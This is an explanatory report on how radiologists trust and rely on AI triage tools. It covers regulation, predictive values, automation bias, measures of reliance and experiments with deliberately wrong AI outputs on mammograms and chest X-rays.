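# Calibrating clinicians' trust in AI radiology triage: training, simulation and supervised use

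## What does an AI triage tool do, and how much trust does it deserve?

An AI triage tool is software that analyses medical scans before a clinician reads them and flags those with a suspected urgent finding so that they are read sooner. Manufacturers sell such tools for bleeding inside the skull, blocked brain arteries, clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs, where delay can harm the patient. The clinician who interprets the scan, here called the reader, is usually a radiologist or a radiologist in training. Any benefit to patients depends on how readers respond to the flags, and therefore on how much they trust the tool. A reader who trusts it too little may leave a flagged scan waiting, while one who trusts it too much may report bleeding that is not there or hurry through a scan that the tool failed to flag.

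AI triage tools are common but far from universal. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, 26% of UK radiology departments reported using AI to put scans in order of urgency, while 58% used it to help interpret them. Every department responded to the census, which the College published in June 2026. Its announcement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, puts the share of departments using any kind of AI at 75%, up from 69% a year earlier. The census counts departments rather than scans, so a department that uses one tool on one type of scan counts the same as a department that uses five tools.

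### One head CT, from scanner to report

Suppose a man of seventy falls at home, hits his head and comes to an emergency department. A doctor there orders a CT, a stack of X-ray slices through the head. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and the scan joins a worklist. In the simplest arrangement, radiologists read scans in order of arrival. The doctor can mark the request as urgent or telephone, but the request reflects the patient's symptoms, and nobody has yet looked at the images. Imaging volumes can be large. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a hospital whose radiologists reported 145,063 chest radiographs in twelve months, or about 400 a day. When a radiologist reaches the man's scan, they scroll through the slices, look for bleeding and everything else a head CT can show, dictate a report and,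 if there is blood, call the emergency department.

A triage tool also receives a copy of the images and scores how much they look like images of a bleed. If the score passes a set threshold, the tool flags the scan. Depending on the hospital's setup, the scan then moves up the worklist, an alert goes to named clinicians, or both. A clinician opens the flagged scan earlier but does the same work as before. If the score falls below the threshold, the tool shows nothing, and the scan waits its turn to be read by a clinician.

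Reordering a queue doesn't give radiologists more reading time, so every scan that moves up pushes others back. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology (2026)* describes a simulation in which prioritisation cut the average time to a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the department built in safeguards. Patients whose urgent finding the tool misses have the most to lose, because flagged scans move ahead of theirs.

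Reported time savings in real hospitals vary widely. The same review cites a deployment for clots in the lungs in which the mean time to a report on positive scans fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites one for brain bleeding in which the median time to detection fell from 512 minutes to 19. But a study by Cody Savage and colleagues at the University of Maryland found that a triage protocol for brain bleeding improved neither radiologists' accuracy nor their reporting times, according to *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Differences in queues probably explain part of the variation, because a tool can save only the time a scan would have spent waiting, and that time is already short in departments that read emergency head CTs promptly.

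### Triage, detection and diagnosis

Unlike triage tools, some radiology AI programs mark possible lesions on the image, and others score how likely a lesion is to be cancer. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, lists triage as a mode of use separate from those in which software reads before, alongside or after the radiologist.

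US regulation defines these tools more precisely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices may be sold in the United States, created a category for them in February 2018, when it classified Viz.ai's ContaCT. The category is called "radiological computer aided triage and notification software" and belongs to class II, the middle of three risk tiers. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), such a device notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. It does not mark or highlight the original image or remove cases from the reading queue, and it runs in parallel with standard care, which remains the default for every patient. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, these devices give no information from the image analysis other than triage and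 notification.

Software that detects or scores lesions falls under separate regulations. In 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage tools, from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency argued that the methods for evaluating a detection device differ from those for evaluating a device that scores a finding the user has already picked out. An experiment on trust that uses marks on mammograms may likewise be a poor guide to what readers do with flags on head CTs. A mark directs the reader to a spot, where they can agree or disagree with it, whereas a flag gives them a reason to open the scan but leaves the whole search still to do.

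However, the distinction between triage and diagnosis is clearer in law than in a reader's mind. A reader who finds a flagged head CT at the top of the list knows what the software detected and cannot forget it while examining the scan. The FDA lists among the risks of these devices that clinicians may use the output for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis, neither of which is its intended use. To address this risk, the FDA requires testing and labelling. The label must describe the training users need, the situations in which the device may fail, and its diagnostic accuracy with the statistical uncertainty.

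### How often is a flag right?

Sensitivity and specificity usually summarise a tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it leaves unflagged. Both describe the tool's output when it is known whether a scan shows bleeding. A clinician reading scans from a worklist sees the tool's output but does not yet know whether bleeding is present, and so needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that show bleeding, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that do not.

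Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of all scans that show the finding. Take 1,000 head CTs, of which 100 show bleeding, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The tool flags 90 of the 100 bleeds and misses 10. Among the 900 scans without bleeding it wrongly flags 6%, which makes 54. The readers see 144 flags, of which 90, or 62.5%, are correct. They also see 856 unflagged scans, and 10 of those, or 1.2%, show bleeding. In general, with sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$,

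$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

Now move the same software to a hospital where 2% of head CTs show bleeding, perhaps because it scans many outpatients with headaches.

| Per 1,000 head CTs | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| False flags | 54 | about 59 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62.5% | about 23% |
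| Unflagged scans | 856 | about 923 |
| Unflagged scans with bleeding | 10 (1.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |

With the same software, a flag that was right more than half the time is now wrong three times in four. The example also makes fairly generous assumptions about the tool's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a systematic review of triage software for four urgent conditions that reported pooled sensitivities and specificities above 80%. If both were exactly 80% and prevalence were 10%, only 31% of flags would be correct.

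A flag with a predictive value of 23% still deserves a quick response, because it marks a scan more than ten times as likely to show bleeding as the average scan in that hospital, and opening the scan early has little downside. But the flag is not reliable enough to accept as a diagnosis. In the UK census, a radiologist who used AI for acute stroke imaging complained to the Royal College of Radiologists that it slowed reporting because its output took time to check and was often wrong. Of the clinical directors whose departments prioritised scans with AI, 23% said that it had reduced workload.

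The absence of a flag is harder to judge. At 10% prevalence, 98.8% of unflagged scans are free of bleeding, but 90% of all scans were already free of bleeding without the tool, and the tool leaves one bleed in ten unflagged. If readers skim unflagged scans because the tool is nearly always right about them, they put the patients whose bleeds it missed at risk to save a few minutes. They also have little chance to learn from experience, because there is only one missed bleed for every 86 unflagged scans at the first hospital and one for roughly every 460 at the second, and a reader who also overlooks the bleed may not hear of it for days, if at all. The FDA made a related point in its reply to a petition from Harrison.ai, which Carey summarises. The petition claimed that radiologists readily notice changes in a device's performance, and the agency replied that the true state of a patient's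 disease may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis.

The right amount of trust in a triage tool differs between flagged and unflagged scans, and between hospitals. It can also differ between scans in the same hospital, because a tool may do worse on small bleeds or blurred images. For this reason, the FDA requires manufacturers to test enough cases from important subgroups. The right amount also depends on the skill of the person reading the scan. In the Maryland study, the radiologists alone outperformed the AI alone. Where that is true, a reader who has examined the scan carefully and disagrees with the tool should usually keep their own reading.

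### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of error

Most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from research on pilots and plant operators. In this report, trust means a clinician's belief that the tool will perform well, combined with a willingness to act on that belief. Lee and See (2004), in an influential review of trust in automation, define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust in a triage tool is calibrated when it matches the tool's performance on the kind of case at hand. At the hospital with 10% prevalence, a reader with calibrated trust expects about five flags in eight to be right. After moving to the hospital with 2% prevalence, the same reader should come to expect fewer than one in four.

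Poorly calibrated trust can lead people to rely on a tool too much or too little. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) takes its terms for these errors from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse means following the computer's advice over one's own judgement, even when the advice is wrong, and disuse means ignoring its warnings. A reader who uses the tool appropriately follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

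Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precaution because the system has given no warning. In triage, compliance means acting on a flag. Many authors use "reliance" for any dependence on a machine, so this report uses "reliance on absent flags" to mean taking less care with a scan because the tool did not flag it. The same person can show little compliance but strong reliance on absent flags. For example, a reader tired of false flags may be slow to open flagged scans and still skim the unflagged ones.

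Each has a characteristic error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice. For example, old calcium deposits look bright on CT, as fresh blood does. If the tool flags a scan because of a deposit and the reader reports a bleed, the patient may be taken off a blood thinner he needs. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, the tool fails to flag a thin layer of blood against the inside of the skull, and a reader who would have found it without the tool reports the scan as normal. Radiologists missed bleeds long before they had AI, so researchers must compare readers with and without the tool to attribute a miss to it.

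Automation bias and complacency both lie behind such errors, and authors often confuse them. Automation bias is letting a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Complacency is narrower and means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. A laboratory experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, shows why the distinction matters. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. Most of those had checked too little, which is complacency, but a fifth had called up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. More checking would not have prevented their error, though this group was only three or four people, none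 of them clinicians.

Alberdi and colleagues also note that researchers don't agree on what complacency is or how to measure it, and they cite Moray's objection that the term blames the operator for what is often a defect of the tool. Wickens and Dixon, whom they also cite, argue that busy operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to save effort for other work. Alberdi's group studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. The software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and the harmful effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted it. A radiologist with a low opinion of a triage tool may therefore still search its unflagged scans with less than full care.

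## How is clinicians' trust in AI measured?

Alberdi's study of mammogram readers suggests that a radiologist's stated opinion of a triage tool does not reliably predict how they use it. Most researchers who study trust in AI still use questionnaires to ask for such opinions. Others record whether a person changes their answer after seeing the AI's, or how much of the evidence they look at before accepting the AI's answer. These measures can give conflicting results for the same person, and all of them need adapting for software that only reorders a worklist.

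### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so asking people about it is a reasonable way to measure it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most popular is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven expressing trust (for example, that the system is dependable) and five expressing distrust. People who agreed with the trust statements tended strongly to reject the distrust statements, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single dimension. Researchers who accept this conclusion reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve into a single score.

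Later tests have not supported the single score. Spain and colleagues found two separate factors, trust and distrust, when they validated the scale for automation. Scharowski and colleagues tested it for AI in a preregistered online experiment. The 1,485 participants observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. A one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly, and only a two-factor model had an acceptable fit.

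The choice affects what a score means. Suppose two radiologists rate a triage tool on a seven-point version of the scale. One averages 5 on the trust statements and 4 on the distrust statements, and the other averages 4 and 2.6. Reversing the distrust ratings gives both an overall score of about 4.6. But the first radiologist trusts the tool more and is also warier of it, perhaps because it once missed a bleed. The two may well check the tool's output differently.

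Researchers also change the wording of the statements. Scharowski's group cites an estimate that more than half of publications do this, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and that few test the altered version. People judge technology differently depending on what it is called, so even a small edit like this could change their answers.

Surveys of clinicians have often asked about AI in general. *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists’ acceptance* points out that a hospital's AI tool can fail because clinicians mistrust that particular tool, whatever they think of AI in general. TrAAIT, a questionnaire that Stevens and Stetson published in 2023, measures clinicians' trust in a particular application. They developed and tested it with staff at a cancer centre who used AI for communication and for dictating notes. It would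 need fresh testing in radiology, because clinicians can see a dictation error on the screen, but a triage tool doesn't show them a bleed it has missed. Questionnaires for the public are even less suited to radiologists. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, validated one for people who take health advice from AI, most of whom can't judge the advice from their own expertise as a radiologist can.

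Many evaluations of clinical AI don't cover trust. *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 45 studies that collected clinicians' feedback on AI tools, and only 15 of them reported anything about trust.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire to measure trust among 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees from seven centres. The participants assessed lung nodules on CT with software that marked each nodule and classified it as benign or malignant. Three times during the study, they rated twelve statements, such as "This model is trustworthy", from 1 to 5. Ewals and colleagues adapted the statements from a questionnaire by Ashoori and Weisz, and their description of the method includes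 no separate test of the adapted version. The statements covered overall trustworthiness, reliability, technical competence and personal attachment, and the researchers averaged all twelve ratings. A radiologist who found the software competent but felt no attachment to it could therefore get a middling trust score.

The same study also tested the radiologists' mental model, meaning what they believed about how the software worked and where it failed. They answered "yes", "no" or "I do not know" to five questions about detecting nodules and six about predicting malignancy, earning a point for each answer that matched the software's true capabilities. A higher score on this test is clearly better, whereas a higher trust score is better only if the tool deserves more trust. The two scores can also change independently, as tutorials raised the mental-model score but left average trust about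 the same. However, the test has to be rewritten for every tool, and a radiologist can know that software performs poorly on small nodules without remembering it when reading a scan.

A more basic problem with rating scales is that they can't show whether a radiologist trusts a tool too much or too little, because a trust score of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. A researcher could instead ask the radiologist how many of the next 100 flagged scans will show bleeding. At a hospital where 62.5% of flags are correct, a radiologist who answers 90 trusts the flags too much.

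Researchers can also ask about trust case by case. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short case descriptions to 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses. For each case, they measured trust with a three-item score and recorded whether the participant accepted the AI's recommendation. Researchers can use such data to check whether trust drops when the recommendation is bad, which a single rating at the end of a study cannot show.

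### Decisions before and after the AI's answer

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it directly. In the usual experiment, a person answers, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two common measures of reliance. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

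Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that do. Both use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the reader switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases in which the reader was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the reader keeps their own correct answer}}{\text{cases in which the reader was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

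In a hypothetical example, a reader judges 100 head CTs for bleeding, first alone and then with an AI's answer. In 10 cases the reader is initially wrong and the AI is right. The reader switches to the AI's answer in 6 of them, so relative AI reliance is 6/10 = 0.60. In 8 cases the reader is initially right and the AI is wrong. The reader keeps the original answer in 5 of them, so relative self-reliance is 5/8 = 0.625. In the remaining 82 cases the reader and the AI agree from the start, correctly in 78 and wrongly in 4, and the reader does not change the answer.

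The table compares this reader with three others who face the same cases.

| Reader | Switches when the AI is right (of 10) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 8) | Agreement rate | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader above | 6 | 3 | 91% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 5 | 4 | 91% | 87% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
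| Mostly switches at the wrong moments | 2 | 7 | 91% | 81% | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Always follows the AI | 10 | 8 | 100% | 88% | 1.00 | 0 |

The top three have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate of 50%, although one decides by coin toss and another is misled by nearly every wrong answer. A perfect user, who switches exactly when the AI is right, would agree with it 92% of the time. An agreement rate in the low nineties could therefore come from excellent use, blind guessing or use that is worse than guessing. The rate is high for everyone because most of the time that users agree with the AI, they had already reached the same answer before seeing it.

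Final accuracy is more informative, but it barely distinguishes the reader who always follows the AI, who scores 88%, from the reader who weighs each case, who scores 89%. The first reader's score would also rise if the AI were better. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either does alone. The second reader narrowly meets this standard, with 89% against 86% unaided and 88% for the AI.

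The two scores need to be read together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, with no idea who is right, will score about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.70 on relative self-reliance. Anyone switching without knowing who is right will have scores that add up to about 1, whatever their switching rate. Only a sum above 1 suggests an ability to tell good advice from bad. The reader in the example has a sum of 1.225, which is slightly better than chance but could easily be luck with so few cases, because 6 switches out of 10 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 31% to 83%.

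This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer's own results. The experiment asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half the reviews shown. Without explanations, participants averaged 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. The two averages add up to 1.01, close to what people would produce if they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, the sum rose to 1.08. Schemmer and colleagues took the first group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Sums of group averages are rough, but most of that self-reliance could have been a general reluctance to change answers.

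A score that combines accepting correct advice with overruling wrong advice can also improve without any sign that people have become better at catching the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that was not specific to clinicians, reports that explanations raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, participants overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

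Researchers have adopted the paired scores fairly quickly but have seldom used them with doctors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective scores. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers. Most also treated reliance as fixed, with little attention to how it develops over time, which a department would want to know after training its radiologists.

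### Confidence in one's own reading

To switch at the right moments, a reader has to judge both the AI and how likely their own reading is to be wrong. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined this second judgement by reanalysing public data from an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture.

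Martin converted each probability into a yes-or-no answer with a level of confidence. For example, a radiologist who put the chance of a collapsed lung at 20% was treated as answering "no" with 80% confidence. Martin then compared each radiologist's average confidence with their average accuracy, taking the judgement of five expert radiologists as the truth. A smaller gap means better calibration, and a radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points. For each patient, Martin calculated accuracy and calibration from the radiologist's readings of other patients, so that one unusually bad reading could not both lower the radiologist's measured skill and inflate their apparent gain from AI.

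The AI raised average accuracy only slightly, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93), almost as much as the average gain. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more, presumably because they had more mistakes to correct.

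The link with calibration is fragile. Calibration had essentially no association with the gain until the analysis adjusted for accuracy. The adjusted result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when each radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054). It is weaker still when calibration is defined by comparing stated probabilities with how often the finding was present (p = 0.24). Martin did not preregister the analysis and had co-authored the earlier experiment with laypeople that suggested the pattern. The data also include no measure of trust in the AI. They still give a reason to measure readers' confidence in their own work alongside their trust in a tool, since a trainee who doubts all their own readings and a senior radiologist who doubts none could give the tool the same trust rating but use it quite differently.

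### What readers check before they decide

One reader may accept an AI flag after glancing at the brightest slice, while another goes through the whole scan. If the flag is correct, both will get the same score on measures based on decisions, and the difference will show only when the tool is wrong. Measures of checking are meant to detect this difference earlier.

Reading time is the easiest measure to collect, because imaging systems already log when a radiologist opens a scan and signs the report, but it is ambiguous. A radiologist may be quick because the scan is easy or because they skimmed it, and a phone call can add ten minutes to a report on a normal scan. Flagged scans will tend to take longer whatever the radiologist thinks of the tool, because more of them contain blood that the radiologist has to describe. A fair comparison therefore uses the same scan with and without its flag.

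Eye tracking gives more detail, using a camera and software to record where on the image the reader looked and for how long. With a head CT, it must also record which slice was on the screen and when. Researchers can then distinguish a bleed that the reader never looked at from one that the reader looked at and dismissed, which call for different remedies. They have used the method with radiologists reading mammograms. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) lists two related measures from earlier work: how quickly people accept a suggestion, and what share of their gaze goes to the AI's output. The second suits software that puts marks or scores on the image. A triage flag may be only a coloured label on the worklist, so for triage, gaze data from the scan itself matter more. Eye tracking also needs special equipment, and radiologists who know that a camera is following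 their eyes may search more carefully than usual.

Bahner and colleagues found a simpler way in the spacecraft simulation they ran with engineering students. The readings of the life-support system stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings a person would need in order to confirm the aid's diagnosis. The share of those readings that the student opened before starting the repair was the automation verification score:

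$$\text{verification score} = \frac{\text{relevant readings the person opened}}{\text{relevant readings needed to check the advice}}$$

A score of 0 means the student accepted the diagnosis without checking it, and 1 means a complete check. The average was about 0.60. While the aid was still diagnosing every fault correctly, the students who later caught its wrong diagnosis averaged 0.89, and those who followed it averaged 0.49. The score therefore distinguished careful from careless users before the aid made an error, though in only 23 people.

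A hospital could build a similar measure from its image viewer's logs. For a flagged head CT, the list might include every slice through the brain, a view in a second plane and the patient's previous scan if there is one. Somebody has to decide what belongs on the list, and experts may disagree. People can also open an image without thinking about it, and the few students who checked everything but still followed the wrong diagnosis had perfect scores.

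### Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. In Schemmer's hotel-review experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice, but average trust was almost the same with explanations (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45).

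Some of this gap is to be expected. A person can follow an adviser they don't trust because it still seems the best option, or trust an adviser in general and reject one piece of advice. Workload also matters, as Wickens and Dixon argued about busy operators. People are also unreliable judges of their own habits. A reader who has gradually stopped looking at the last few slices of unflagged scans has no particular moment to report on a questionnaire.

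Behaviour can be misread too. Ewals and colleagues point out that a radiologist who doesn't change a reading after seeing the AI's output doesn't necessarily distrust the AI. The radiologist may have already reached the same conclusion, or may be right to disagree. The AI may also have found an extra nodule that makes no difference because the radiologist had already seen a larger, more suspicious one.

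Trust can also grow from agreement that is weak evidence of accuracy. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* said they gained confidence in an AI triage program for chest X-rays when its output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. A match with the radiologist's report is decent evidence that the tool was right, but a match with the doctor's own reading is weaker evidence because both may have missed the same thing.

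### Separate scores for flagged and unflagged scans

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both require a first answer without the AI, which is difficult to get with triage tools because the flag appears before the reader opens the scan. If researchers hide the flag, the reader has to search the whole scan unaided, so researchers can't observe any tendency to skim unflagged scans. Both measures also leave out cases in which the reader and the AI gave the same wrong answer. In triage, these include omission errors, in which the reader misses a finding that the AI did not flag.

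Researchers can avoid this problem by having the same people read the same scans twice, once with the tool's output visible and once without. Martin reanalysed data from an experiment that included three designs. In the first, each radiologist read different patients with and without AI, so differences between the patients add noise. In the second, they read the same patients under both conditions in separate sessions. In the third, the AI's predictions appeared during a second look at the same scans, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of looking twice. The second design suits triage best, provided the sessions are far enough apart for readers to forget the scans.

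The results then need to be split into four types, by whether the tool flagged the scan and whether bleeding was present. Suppose a radiologist reads 160 head CTs in both conditions, 40 of each type.

| Type of scan (40 of each) | Radiologist's report | Tool hidden | Tool visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, bleeding present | Bleeding | 32 | 39 |
| Flagged, no bleeding | Bleeding (a false alarm) | 2 | 4 |
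| Unflagged, bleeding present | Bleeding | 32 | 26 |
| Unflagged, no bleeding | Bleeding (a false alarm) | 2 | 1 |

With the tool, the radiologist found seven more of the bleeds it flagged but six fewer of those it missed. The second change, a drop from 32 to 26, resulted from relying on absent flags. Commission errors rose slightly, from 2 to 4. Overall accuracy was 140 out of 160 in both conditions, so a single score would not show these changes.

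Separate scores also let a hospital apply the results to its own mix of scans. In the earlier example, where 10% of head CTs show bleeding, the tool flags 90 bleeds in every 1,000 scans and misses 10. At the rates in the table, this radiologist would find about 16 more of the bleeds the tool flagged and one or two fewer of those it missed. The test set made the harm look nearly as large as the benefit because it contained as many missed bleeds as flagged ones. Researchers can hardly avoid overrepresenting missed bleeds, since collecting 40 of them at the natural rate would take about 4,000 scans.

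Compliance with a flag includes both how quickly the radiologist opens the scan and what they report, and the two should be scored separately. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan within two minutes, searches it and reports no bleeding has used a false flag as intended, but an agreement rate would count the case as a disagreement. The direction of a disagreement also matters. In the skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, laypeople tended towards false alarms rather than missed cancers, and their response to the AI depended on their first answer. Radiologists may likewise find it easier to add a bleed to their findings because the tool flagged the scan than to remove one because it didn't.

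Checking should also be measured separately for periods with and without an alarm. Bahner and colleagues counted clicks per minute while the aid showed no alarm, in addition to the verification score. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked as much during these periods as students who caught it. Handling alarms carefully and watching carefully without them were separate habits, so a test of one would have been a poor measure of the other.

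Questionnaires can also ask about flags and their absence in separate items. One of the primary care doctors said that a briefing on the chest X-ray program's high sensitivity gave her "mental reassurance" that a scan it reported as normal was most likely normal. A general question about whether the program is trustworthy would not have revealed this belief, which may well have been correct. Researchers could measure it by asking her how many of 1,000 unflagged scans contain the finding and comparing her answer with the true figure.

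## What do readers without special training do when the AI is wrong?

To see what clinicians do when an AI is wrong, researchers have them read scans with software whose errors are known in advance. Many of these are planted errors, which the researchers put into the test set on purpose, often at a higher rate than a hospital would expect. The researchers did not report teaching readers to catch the AI's errors in any of the experiments below, so the results are a baseline for training to improve on. None of the experiments tested a triage tool. Most used real or simulated software that rates or marks mammograms or chest X-rays.

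### Two experiments from 2023

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America describes the design in a news article, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

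Radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 20% to 46% of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. This gap includes the help from good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. Suppose a group would rate 60% of these mammograms correctly on its own. If good suggestions raised that to 80% and bad ones cut it to 20%, bad advice would account for only 40 points of the 60-point gap.

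Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also measured how readers did without AI. Six radiologists at one US site read 90 chest X-rays, half showing lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They read the same set four times, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed these labels came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them. Twelve of the 90 labels (13%) were wrong: 4 cancers labelled normal and 8 cancer-free X-rays labelled abnormal.

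In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session, the result stayed in the file and a box marked the suspect region on every X-ray labelled abnormal. They excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, leaving five. The table gives their error rates on the X-rays with wrong labels.

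| Session | Cancers missed (4 cancers labelled normal) | False alarms (8 cancer-free X-rays labelled abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers. The researchers had picked cases that radiologists were likely to get right, so the wrong labels changed judgements that had been fairly secure. However, with five radiologists reading four cancers each, there were only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval around the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

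The two sessions without boxes come closest to triage, because the label indicated that something was wrong but not where. They resemble triage more closely for flagged scans than for unflagged ones, because a triage tool displays no message when it finds nothing, whereas Bernstein's radiologists saw and heard the word "normal", which is a stronger message.

### Findings the AI missed

Software that marks suspicious areas leaves an area unmarked when it finds nothing suspicious, much as a triage tool leaves a scan unflagged. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how experienced readers respond to unmarked areas. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it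 scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. A camera tracked their eyes in both rounds.

The researchers had filled the test set with real errors made by the software. It had missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and marked something suspicious in 14 that were cancer-free, so it was wrong on 28 of the 60 (47%). On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

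Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one spot. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib's team interprets the lower rate as a sign of reduced search effort. That may be right, but the rate fell by only about 6% while detection fell by nearly half. The rate is also an average over the whole mammogram, so it can't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

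Individual fixations also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' abstract links this to the false alarms, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes it to the missed cancers.

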